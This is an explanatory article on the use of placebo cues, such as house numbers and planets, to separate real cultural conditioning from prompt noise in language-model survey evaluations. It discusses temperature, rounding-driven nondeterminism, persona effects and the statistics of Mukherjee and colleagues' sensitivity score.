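# Placebo controls in cultural prompting: telling cultural conditioning from noise in language model evaluation

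## What a cultural prompt is supposed to show, and why it needs a control

Cultural prompting means telling a language model to answer as a person from a particular country or culture would. Researchers use it to find out what a model's answers assume about different societies, and developers use it to bring those answers closer to the views of the people who will read them. A model's answers also change for reasons that have nothing to do with culture. Even so, both groups tend to conclude that culture must be the cause if the answer changes when the country in the instruction changes.

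A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, the model repeatedly computes a probability for each possible next token, given everything before it, and then draws one token from that distribution. The sampling temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a survey question with several answer options: an option with probability $p_k$ receives a new weight proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to "agree" and 0.4 to "disagree". At T = 1 it answers "agree" in about six runs out of ten. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at T = 2 it becomes 55 to 45. As T approaches zero, the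 model almost always picks the likelier option. Researchers set the temperature to zero to get the most probable token at each step, a method that a University of Washington lecture lists as greedy decoding.

An experiment on cultural prompting gives the model a fixed set of test or survey questions, called items, and varies the text before them. The researcher adds a cue, which is a word or phrase, to see whether the answers change. A cultural cue is meant to evoke a culture, and can be a country, a personal name or a dish. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a very simple one. Their neutral instruction was "You are an average person answering a survey question," and the cultural version added "from Japan" after "person." The items came from a standard survey of cultural values. For one item, the model rated from 1 to 5 how important it is, in an ideal job,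 to have a boss one can respect.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used the method both to probe models for bias and to steer them. They took ten questions from large international values surveys whose answers place each country on a two-dimensional map, with one axis running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. They put these questions to five OpenAI models and measured each model's distance from each population on the map. With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Naming the country cut its average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71 per cent of countries and territories.

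Many bias probes go further and rely on the country-prompted answers themselves. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) describes two common versions. In one, a researcher calls a model biased towards Germany over Morocco because it scores higher against German norms when prompted as a German than against Moroccan norms when prompted as a Moroccan. In the other, the reason is that the model's answers without any cue agree more often with its German-prompted answers than with its Moroccan-prompted ones. Both versions use the prompted answers as a proxy for what the model has learned about each country, so if those answers partly reflect accidental effects of the prompt, the bias score does too.

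### The usual inference

Spelled out, the argument from a changed answer to a cultural explanation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model's answers differ between cues.
2. The prompts differ only in the cultural meaning of the cue.
3. Therefore the model is responding to culture.

Anyone with access to a model can check that the answers differ, but the argument breaks down when it assumes that the prompts differ only in cultural meaning. At least four things can make two answers differ: random sampling, the wording, the presence of any persona at all, and the meaning of the cue. Only the meaning of the cue could count as cultural, and even that interpretation needs care.

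Because a model's answers are drawn at random when the temperature is above zero, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and many studies set the temperature well above zero. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes cultural prompting at a temperature of 1.0 with up to 20 answers per questionnaire item. Luther and Brown set the temperature to its maximum to imitate the spread of opinion in a human population, and averaged 50 simulated respondents per condition. Averaging reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. The share of answers that change when the identical prompt is rerun is called the rerun floor, and any cue will appear to cause at least that much change.

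Separately, two phrasings with the same meaning (wording variants) can get different answers from the same model. The rate at which this happens is the paraphrase baseline. To account for this variation, Tao and colleagues wrote ten variants of their persona, with "typical person" or "world citizen" in place of "average human being", and averaged over all ten.

Prompts can also differ in persona, the description of who is supposed to be answering. Both instructions in Luther and Brown contain a persona, so adding "from Japan" adds only a country. Other designs control for persona less carefully. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, print a pair of example prompts in which the generic version is the bare survey question and the cultural version first tells the model that it is a citizen of the United States. (Their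 method section also mentions averaging over neutral personas, so the full experiment may be better controlled than the example.) In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* the direct condition instructs the model to answer "without adopting a culture or persona", while the role-play condition asks for the values of a named culture. The analysis then keeps English answers for the direct condition and, except for Singapore, local-language answers for the role-play condition, so persona, culture and language all change at once. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, separates culture from language by changing the language while keeping the country label the same. If the scores then hold steady, the effect comes from the label, but it could be due to either the label's meaning or its mere presence.

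A persona may change a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the culture it names. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria, first with no persona and then with ten, made by crossing five social roles (a professor, a teenage boy and so on) with two Igbo states. All ten personas raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 8.1 to 12.8 percentage points. All ten lowered the accuracy of AfriqueQwen 14B, a model built for African languages, by roughly five or six points. Uzor and colleagues doubt that Llama's gain reflects knowledge, and suggest that a persona prompts the model to answer more carefully. That is plausible, and a purely cultural explanation is hard to reconcile with the opposite result in AfriqueQwen. But every persona in the experiment was Igbo,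 so showing that any persona would have the same effect would require testing one with no connection to Igbo culture.

A cultural cue can also change answers through meanings other than culture. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show this kind of problem in an experiment on prices. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a shopper looking at a product, varied the product's price, and had the model fill in details that the prompt had left blank. When the current price went up, so did the price the shopper had supposedly paid last time and the price of the competing product. In a real experiment, those facts are fixed before the price is varied, but the model made them up to fit the prompt. As a result, when the price increased, simulated demand rose before it fell, whereas about a thousand human respondents simply bought less. Similarly, "from Japan"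 may lead the model to assume an age, income or city. A shift in answers caused by an assumed age is a response to what the cue means, but few researchers would want to report it as a finding about Japanese culture.

Cultural conditioning is a change in answers that depends on the cultural meaning of the cue. Perturbation noise is a change caused by altering the prompt at all, whatever the alteration means. This noise can be systematic rather than random. If a persona of any kind makes a model more careful, the effect will go in the same direction every time, and averaging over more runs will only make it look more reliable.

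### The comparison with a drug trial

Mukherjee and colleagues liken testing a cultural prompt to testing a drug, with the items as patients and the cues as treatments. Comparing a model's "Japanese" answers with its "German" ones is like giving two drugs to two groups and looking for a difference. Comparing either with the answers to an uncued prompt is like examining patients before and after treatment. Both designs lack a group that receives an inert pill, which drug trials normally include. The equivalent of that pill is a placebo cue, such as a house number, which has the same form as a cultural cue but should have no bearing on the answer. Culturally neutral items can also help. Their correct answers are the same everywhere (a chemistry question, say), so even a cultural cue should not change the model's answers.

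In one respect, the model experiment is easier than a drug trial. The researcher can test every item with every cue, and so doesn't have to randomise items into groups, as a trial does with patients, and hope that the groups match.

The comparison with a drug trial is weaker in other respects. A sugar pill works partly through the patient's mind; Benedetti (2025), in *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect*, names expectation and learning among the main mechanisms. A model has no hope of recovery, so "placebo" here refers only to a comparison condition and does not explain why answers change. Blinding does not transfer well either, because trial patients do not know which pill they have, whereas the cultural cue is visible in the prompt. A researcher can hide from the model that other prompts name other countries, but Gui and Toubia argue that hiding this lets the model fill in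 a different background for each condition. They recommend disclosing the design in the prompt, which improved the results for simulated shoppers. This remedy looks doubtful for cultural probing, because a model told that only the nationality varies is in effect answering a new question about how much difference nationality should make.

A closer parallel is the improvement in a trial that has nothing to do with belief. Patients in the placebo group improve partly because illnesses fluctuate and people tend to enrol when they feel worst. Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, pooled 37 trials that each compared no treatment, placebo and active treatment. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, placebo patients by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. So more than half of the change in the placebo group would have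 happened without any pill, and Krogsbøll and colleagues call it an error to attribute all of that change to the placebo. Benedetti likewise distinguishes the placebo response, which is everything that happens after the pill, from the placebo effect, which is the psychological part, and says that only comparison with an untreated group can separate the two.

Rerunning an identical prompt serves the same purpose in a model experiment as an untreated group in a medical trial. When a prompt includes a house number, some of the answers that change would have changed on a rerun, and some would have changed under any rewording. The comparison is imperfect because untreated patients mostly get better, while a rerun can move an answer in either direction. But when a study counts changed answers regardless of direction, opposite changes add to the total instead of cancelling out.

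A researcher also cannot borrow the size of the placebo response from another study, because estimates differ. In *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, Kirsch estimates that depression changed 25 per cent as much in untreated groups as in drug groups, and 75 per cent as much in placebo groups. The corresponding figures in Krogsbøll and colleagues are 35 and 43 per cent.

A prompt experiment unrelated to culture shows clearly why a control is needed. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes tests of a very small language model trained only on French. Placing a list of French–English word pairs before English test questions seemed to raise its scores by 5 to 9 points on three tasks, as if the model were using the vocabulary. Part of the gain came from a change in the answer format. With the format held constant, the relevant word list added 2.33 points over the bare prompt,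 and a list of unrelated statements added 2.60. The difference of −0.27 points means that the relevant content had essentially no effect. Results from such a small model don't show how large the problem is in commercial systems. But comparing the word list only with the bare prompt would have wrongly suggested that the vocabulary helped, and many studies of cultural prompting make only that kind of comparison.

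### Three claims to keep apart

A study of cultural prompting can support any of three claims, which researchers often conflate. The weakest is that the model reacts to the cue. Showing this requires only a flip rate, the share of items whose answer differs between two conditions, that is clearly above the rerun floor. A stronger claim is that the model reacts to the cue's cultural meaning, which requires the cultural cue to have an effect that a placebo cue does not. The strongest is that the model reacts accurately. Showing this requires data from real people and a signed effect, meaning a change measured as towards or away from the answers that members of the culture give.

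Models often change their answers in response to a cultural prompt without accurately matching the culture it names. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was Finnish, its distance from Finland grew from 0.20 to 2.43. When Luther and Brown told eight models that they were French, all eight landed closer to the United States than to France. Abels and colleagues found that Gemma 4, an open model from Google, moved only part of the way towards the countries it was supposed to represent.

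The Finnish result also shows that a distance is hard to interpret by itself. GPT-4o may represent Finland in an exaggerated way, which would count as cultural conditioning, though inaccurate. But its uncued answers were already very close to the Finnish ones, so almost any shift, cultural or not, would have worsened the match. Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, three of the other four places where the match worsened most, had also started within 0.6 units. For countries that start far away, even a random shift has a fair chance of improving the match. Jordan's improvement is harder to explain this way, because its distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 and a random shift of that length would seldom end so close to the target.

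Better alignment does not by itself prove that the model used the meaning of the cue. In the full results in Luther and Brown, GPT-4.1 was 245 points from Japan, summed over six dimensions of culture, when the prompt named no country. Prompting it as Japanese reduced the distance to 221, which a researcher who saw only those two figures would record as a modest success. But prompting it as Indian reduced the distance from Japan to 92. GPT-4, by contrast, came closest to Japan when the prompt said Japan.

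## Why irrelevant words change a model's answers

A language model has no separate step for discarding irrelevant parts of a prompt. Every token enters the calculation that produces the answer, so any token can change the result, even one in a house number. Whether it does depends largely on how close the model already was to answering differently. A cultural cue can also change answers in ways that its meaning can't easily explain, as when prompting GPT-4.1 as Indian brought it much closer to Japan.

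### From an added word to a changed answer

A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's vector with a weighted mix of information from the tokens in the prompt. The weights are positive and add up to one, so an extra token takes at least a little weight from the others and adds some of its own content to the mix.

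Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, traced this process for long strings of slashes placed before a question. If attention originally produced an output $A$ for some token, then with the slashes it produces roughly

$$\lambda A + b,$$

where $\lambda$ is a factor below one (the original tokens have lost some weight) and $b$ is the contribution of the slashes. The next part of the layer receives these altered vectors, and its internal values, or activations, spread out, with fewer near zero and more that are large. To test whether the activations were responsible for the change in the model's performance, Shi and colleagues pushed near-zero activations outwards directly, with no slashes in the prompt, and obtained similar gains on reasoning tests. That is fairly good evidence of a causal link for slashes. A house number consists of different tokens and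 would presumably push the activations in a different direction.

After the last layer, the model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the standard formula for turning the scores $y_i$ into probabilities at temperature $T$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}.$$

When there are two options, their probabilities at temperature $T$ depend only on the gap $g$ between their scores, and the higher-scoring option has probability $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$.

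Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model's score for "agree" is 0.1 higher than its score for "disagree". "Agree" then has a probability of 52.5 per cent. If an irrelevant cue shifts the gap by 0.2 towards "disagree", the probability of "agree" falls to 47.5 per cent. On another item, "agree" leads by 4 and has a probability of 98.2 per cent, which the same shift reduces to 97.8 per cent. The cue changes the gap by the same amount on both items, but it changes the leading answer only on the first.

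Temperature affects how large the change looks. At temperature 1, the share of "agree" answers on the first item falls by five percentage points, which a researcher would need many runs to detect. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model always picks the most likely option, so the answer goes from "agree" every time to "disagree" every time. Greedy decoding therefore hides small shifts on most items and turns them into complete reversals on a few.

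For small shifts at temperature 1, the change in probability is approximately $p(1-p)$ times the shift in the gap. This factor is 0.25 when the options are tied, 0.16 when the leader has 80 per cent, and less than 0.02 when it has 98 per cent. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports the same pattern for tiny numerical variations on graphics processors, which had a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

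Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, gave the open model Qwen3.6 small logic problems that asked whether a set of statements could all be true together. Chen took the problems the model had correctly judged impossible and, without changing the prompts, added a fixed bonus to the score of the wrong answer. A bonus of 1 flipped 16.7 per cent of the answers, a bonus of 2 flipped 75 per cent, and a bonus of 4 flipped them all, so most of the correct answers had led by between 1 and 2. Problems whose correct answer was the one given the bonus did not change. An irrelevant cue that favoured "agree" would likewise move a whole questionnaire in one direction, and the result could easily be mistaken for a cultural trait.

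Real text doesn't shift every item by the same amount, however. Chen also trained prefixes, sequences of vectors optimised to change the model's answers, and tested whether a uniform shift could describe each prefix's effect on the scores. It could for Gemma 4 31B, where it accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation, but for two Qwen models it predicted the new score gaps worse than guessing their average. If ordinary words behave similarly, a researcher can't measure a cue's irrelevant effect on a few items and subtract it from the rest.

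### Why identical prompts can differ at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw, the same prompt often produces different answers because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Imagine a machine that keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions.

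A machine that repeats the same additions in the same order will round them in the same way, so rounding is only part of the explanation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how the order can change. A commercial server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and its software may choose a different order of calculation when the size or shape of the batch changes. The developer Willison (2025) quotes an article in which the company Thinking Machines Lab says the main cause is that batch size varies with the load on the server. Other people's requests can therefore alter the last digits of a researcher's scores.

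In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) isolated the effect of batching by running the same text through a small Qwen model twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs matched exactly. In the batch, the model's top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 were among the 4.3 per cent of steps where the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. This is expected, because a small change in scores can reverse the top two only when they are already close.

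The number of changes depended heavily on technical settings. The top choice changed at 320 steps with bfloat16, a coarser number format, but never with a finer 32-bit format. The effect of batching also depended on text length. At 512 tokens, batching didn't change the score gaps at any batch size tested, while at 384 tokens it changed them in batches of 8 and 16 but not 32. A rerun floor of zero at one prompt length may therefore not be zero for slightly longer or shorter prompts.

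These differences matter more when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so after one different word it is continuing a different text. If the chance of a changed token at each step is $q$, and the steps are independent, the chance that at least one changes in an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a version of the small model that was fine-tuned on school mathematics. Its solutions averaged 119 tokens, and about 0.66 per cent of steps changed (197 out of roughly 30,000). At that rate, the formula predicts that 54 per cent of the solutions will differ somewhere, and 53.8 per cent did. Some of these probably reached the same final number by a slightly different route, so the share of changed answers would be lower. An irrelevant cue can start the same process, presumably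 with a larger initial disturbance than a rounding error.

Reasoning can also lead a model to the same answer despite differences in the text, at least when the question has a correct answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces. These edits reduced its accuracy by 2.79 percentage points when it answered directly and by 2.38 when it reasoned in writing first, so reasoning helped only slightly. It may help less on a survey question about the importance of a good boss, which has no correct answer, but neither study tested opinion questions.

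### An effect can be repeatable and still arbitrary

Random sampling and server load make a model's answer vary from run to run, whereas an irrelevant word can have a repeatable effect. On a fixed machine at temperature zero, a house number that changes an answer today will change it in the same way tomorrow. The change is still arbitrary, because the number is not a reason to answer differently, and another number might have had no effect or the opposite one.

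To see why rerunning the prompt doesn't help, write the score gap for item $i$ with cue $c$ on run $r$ as

$$g_{icr} = a_i + m_{ic} + q_{ic} + e_{icr}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the gap without any cue, $m_{ic}$ is the effect of the cue's meaning, $q_{ic}$ is the arbitrary effect of its particular tokens, and $e_{icr}$ is the variation between runs. Averaging over many runs shrinks only the last term, so it gives a precise estimate of the sum $m_{ic}+q_{ic}$ but not of either part. If each country has only one phrase, simulating fifty respondents instead of five does not help separate the two effects. Separating them requires other phrases with the same meaning, or cues with no relevant meaning.

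In Chen's experiment, Qwen3.6 correctly judged this argument valid: all Q are P, all R are Q, therefore some P are R. (The problems assume that every category has members.) The model judged the same argument invalid when it came after the words "island compass mark. silver ribbon knot. calm compass needle." Chen had searched a bank of neutral phrases for ones that changed answers on a development set, then tried the selected phrases on new problems. The compass phrase changed the answers to 8.7 per cent of the development examples and none of the test examples. Across eight such searches, the selected phrases changed between 0 and 12.5 per cent of the development answers and none of the test answers.

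Those percentages come from at most 24 examples in each set, so 8.7 per cent is two examples, and Chen chose the phrase partly because it had flipped them. Even with 24 independent examples, seeing no flips would be compatible with a true flip rate of almost 12 per cent. These examples were less informative than that because they were four wordings each of only six logical forms. The experiment shows that a phrase can reverse particular answers without a general effect that carries over to others, but it doesn't show that neutral phrases are harmless on new items.

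Changes like these can leave average accuracy almost the same. In *perturber*, which describes a tool for making small edits to prompts, Tran (2026) reports early results from multiple-choice science questions. One edit swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there". It changed around fifty answers on each model, but accuracy barely moved on any of them because about as many answers became correct as became wrong. Tran also lists individual answers that became wrong after an edit as slight as a doubled space. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

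In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) studied demographic rather than cultural prompting. They asked models to label texts, for example as toxic or not, as a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning altered between 2 and 19 per cent of the labels from InstructGPT, depending on the dataset, and up to 35 per cent of those from OPT-IML, an open model from the same period. They also found no text whose label changed in all 17 models when they added a demographic profile. If a profile's meaning alone had driven the changes, one would expect at least some texts to change label in every model. Beck and colleagues recommended that any experiment with demographic prompts include a test of how much the wording matters. That advice still applies, although these models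 are long obsolete and the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

### Slashes, names and favourite colours

Irrelevant text can also improve a model's accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested their strings of slashes on six open models, averaging five runs for each. All six improved on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 5.2 points, but AIME has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain is between one and two extra correct answers per run. They also note that the string's length, type and position affect the result, so other strings may not produce the same gains. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 17 types of filler, including number sequences and lists of animals, and found that whether a filler helped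 or did harm depended on its type, the task, the model and the worked examples in the prompt.

This means that better performance after a cultural cue is no stronger evidence of cultural conditioning than worse performance. Slashes look nothing like a persona, but Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Principled Personas*. They gave nine open models more than 21,000 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, at temperature zero. Some prompts gave the model one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") and others one of six favourite colours ("Your favorite color is green"). Neither should affect whether it can solve an algebra problem. For each task, they compared the model's score without a persona with its score under the worst of the names or the worst of the colours. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. The difference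 was statistically significant in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and on whether the persona was a name or a colour.

The 30-point figure is an extreme, and it is larger because Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst persona in each group. The worst of several noisy results will look bad even if no persona has any real effect. If twelve names differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest score would average about 1.6 points below the mean. But selection can't be the full explanation, because irrelevant personas also significantly reduced performance in a separate statistical model that estimated average effects.

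On 3 to 14 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, the score without a persona was significantly lower than the score with *every* name or *every* colour. This looks like an effect of having a persona, whatever its content. Uzor and colleagues similarly found that all ten Igbo personas made Llama more accurate. For cultural work, favourite colours are a more useful comparison than names, because a name such as Yumi or Muhammad is irrelevant to algebra but would be a cultural cue in a values survey.

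### Whether stronger models are less affected

The evidence only partly supports the idea that stronger models are more stable. Score gaps give some reason to expect it, because a model that knows the answer to a question should usually give it a large lead, which an irrelevant word will seldom overturn. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found no significant relation between size and robustness to irrelevant personas. They also tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes, or having them revise an answer they had first given without a persona. These measures made the models of 70 billion parameters or more significantly more robust, but did not help for the nine models as a whole.

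Romanou and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, in a version from October 2026. They edited six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that preserved the correct answers. The table shows the accuracy lost under the worst edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks. The "added context" category includes personas, emotional phrases and explanations, and is the closest to a placebo cue. The last column also covers typos and similar changes to words, and padding with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines.

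| Model | Added context (points lost) | Paraphrase (points lost) | Average over four kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

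The most stable model overall is a strong commercial one and the least stable is a small open one, but the order in between doesn't follow capability. GPT-5 lost more than the smallest Qwen model, and the middle-sized Qwen lost more than the one half its size. Running with minimal reasoning may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. With added context, all three Qwen models lost less than either commercial model. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the table doesn't show how sensitive the best current models are.

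The average drop in accuracy also understates how often answers change, for the reason Tran's results illustrate. Romanou and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the variation in correctness came from models answering the same question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, rather than from some questions being harder than others. Wording accounted for about half of the variation in most of the open models, and for less than that but still more than a quarter in the commercial models. These figures are upper limits because each prompt ran only once, and some answers would have changed on a rerun with the same wording.

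Results from benchmarks like these may be a poor guide to cultural surveys. On a chemistry question, greater capability can widen the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its scores for the others. On a question about whether people can generally be trusted, there may be no reason for the gap to widen, and a model that represents a divided population well should score the options close together. Mukherjee and colleagues tested placebo cues in 2024 and found GPT-4 much more stable than the other models, but much of their test consisted of questions with a correct answer.

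## The first placebo experiment: countries and foods against planets and house numbers

In 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues tested cultural prompting against a placebo, as a drug trial would. They gave four language models the same items with cultural cues, such as countries and foods, and with placebo cues, such as planets and house numbers, and compared how much the answers varied. For Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the placebo cues caused about as much variation as the cultural ones. GPT-4's answers varied less. All four models are old, so the results don't show how much a current model's answers would vary. The design is still worth understanding because later studies can reuse it or repeat its mistakes.

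### How the experiment worked

The four types of cultural cue were a country, a personal name, a favourite food, and the word a man uses for his wife. The five placebo types were a disease, a hobby, a programming language, a planet and a house number. Each type had 30 cues. Mukherjee and colleagues matched the cultural cues by country, so that Morocco went with Youssef, tagine and "Marat". They had no reason to match the placebo cues, so they chose a varied set for each type.

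They also wrote five wordings for each type. One of the food prompts was "If a person enjoys tagine, how would they approach this task?", and one of the house-number prompts was "How would someone living at 44 go about answering this?"

The experiment used 50 items from each of four datasets. EtiCor and CALI were supposed to be sensitive to culture. EtiCor contains statements about etiquette in different regions. CALI contains sentence pairs, and the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People from different cultures may disagree about the answer. The supposedly neutral items were science questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and everyday moral judgements from ETHICS. For EtiCor and ETHICS, the model labels each statement acceptable or unacceptable.

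Each model answered 270,000 prompts, covering nine cue types, 30 cues of each type, five wordings and 200 items. The temperature was zero throughout. The GPT models returned only the chosen option. Llama and Mistral didn't do this reliably, so they wrote out an explanation and GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted the answer from it. Mukherjee and colleagues checked 50 of these extractions by hand and found three errors. That is 6 per cent, but with such a small sample the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent. Some of what looks like variation in these two models may therefore come from the extraction.

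If a model uses cues sensibly, its answers should vary most when a culturally sensitive item is paired with a cultural cue. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore predicted a lot of variation for cultural cues on EtiCor and CALI, and very little for any other combination of cue and dataset. They argued that if a model didn't show this pattern, researchers should be extra cautious about using cultural prompts to probe it.

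### What the sensitivity score measures

To measure variation, Mukherjee and colleagues first counted how many of the five wordings led to each option. With "Python" as the cue, for example, four wordings might lead to "acceptable" and one to "unacceptable". They repeated the count for the other 29 programming languages, took the variance of the 30 counts for each option, and averaged the variances. If $A_{jo}$ is the number of wordings that lead to option $o$ with cue $j$, and the item has $O$ options, the score is

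$$v = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o=1}^{O}\operatorname{Var}_j(A_{jo}).$$

The published charts show the average of this score over the 50 items in a dataset.

A model can get a fairly high score without responding to the cues at all. Suppose that on some ETHICS item, every prompt has a probability $p = 0.8$ of leading to "unacceptable", whatever the cue. The number of "unacceptable" answers out of five then has a variance of

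$$5p(1-p) = 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.8.$$

The count for "acceptable" is five minus that number, so it has the same variance, and the score is also 0.8. Among 30 cues, about ten would produce "unacceptable" under all five wordings, twelve under four, six under three, and one or two under only two. If those cues were countries, a reader could easily take the gap between a country with five and a country with two as a difference in moral outlook.

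This floor also depends on the number of options. If option $o$ has probability $p_o$ regardless of the cue, the expected score is

$$\frac{5}{O}\left(1-\sum_o p_o^2\right).$$

The table applies this to the four datasets, assuming the leading option has probability 0.8 and the others share the rest equally.

| Dataset | Expected role | Options per item | Expected score with no cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
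| EtiCor | Culturally sensitive | 2 | 0.80 |
| CALI | Culturally sensitive | 3 | 0.57 |
| ETHICS | Neutral | 2 | 0.80 |
| MMLU | Neutral | 4 | 0.43 |

A model that was equally unsteady on both datasets would score almost twice as high on EtiCor as on MMLU, which could look like the predicted effect of culture. ETHICS is a fairer comparison for EtiCor because it has the same number of options.

Because the temperature was zero, the 0.8 in this calculation stands for the arbitrary effects of particular combinations of words. The calculation assumes that these effects are unrelated across prompts. If one wording always led to "acceptable" and the other four always led to "unacceptable", the overall share would still be 0.8, but every cue would have the same count and the score would be zero. The true floor may therefore be lower than 0.8, and finding it requires data on the responses to each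 wording.

A cue that moves all five wordings together has a much larger effect on the score. Imagine an etiquette item on which six of the 30 countries differ from the rest, and a model that always answers accordingly. Six cues would have a count of five for "acceptable" and 24 would have a count of zero, giving a variance of $25 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 4$, five times the floor. For any two-option item, if $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to different wordings of the same cue, and $p$ is the same for every wording, the expected score is

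$$5p(1-p)(1+4\rho).$$

Reporting whether a cue's wordings agree would be more informative than reporting the raw score. Agreement wouldn't prove that the effect was cultural, since a house number could also shift the answers in the same direction under all five wordings, but it would show that the cue had a consistent effect. In the charts, the averages for the cultural and placebo groups are all below 1.4, close enough to the floor that much of the variation could come from wordings shifting the answers in different directions.

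The score also misses any effect that all 30 cues have in common. If every country turned "acceptable" into "unacceptable", the score would be zero even though every answer had changed. The score also has no direction, so it is the same whether "India" moves an answer towards what Indians say or away from it. For this reason, a later study of demographic prompts, *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), also examined whether the changes were systematic.

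### What the models did

Mukherjee and colleagues found similar variation with cultural and placebo cues for Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5. Some placebo cues had especially large effects. Diseases caused more variation in Llama's answers to the MMLU science questions than any other cue type, including countries. Programming languages had a large effect on Llama's answers to EtiCor and ETHICS. Mistral was sensitive to diseases on MMLU and CALI, to hobbies on EtiCor and to programming languages on ETHICS.

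They report no significance tests for any of these comparisons. Despite the 270,000 runs, any conclusion about etiquette questions in general rests on only 50 questions. If the scores of individual items had a standard deviation of 1, an average over 50 items would have a standard error of 0.14, and a difference between two datasets would have a standard error of 0.2. Comparisons between cue types on the same items should be more precise, but without the item-level results a reader can't tell which differences are real. Finding no clear difference between cultural and placebo cues also doesn't show that they have the same effect.

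Mukherjee and colleagues also counted how many of Llama's 50 MMLU answers each cue changed from the uncued answer, using the majority answer across the cue's five wordings. Up to 15 answers changed, depending on the cue. "India" changed seven, the fewest of any country, while "biryani", the matching food, changed 14. They took this as further evidence that the changes weren't systematic.

Differences of this size could arise even if the cues had no effect. The appendix lists five wordings for each cue type but only one uncued prompt for each dataset and answer format. Suppose the uncued answers came from a single prompt, and each prompt gives the most common answer with probability 0.8. About ten of the 50 uncued answers would then differ from the most common one. A majority of five wordings would give the most common answer about 94 per cent of the time, so each cue would appear to change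 nearly all of those ten. Two or three of the other 40 would also change by chance, for an expected total of about 12. Across 30 countries and 30 foods, the totals would typically range from about 8 to 16.

Llama's results look much like that. The calculation is only an illustration, because real items are not all equally unsteady, but it means that seven changes for India and 14 for biryani are poor evidence that the two cues differ. India also had the fewest changes of 30 countries, and since those counts are noisy, almost any cue would look disruptive compared with the lowest of them.

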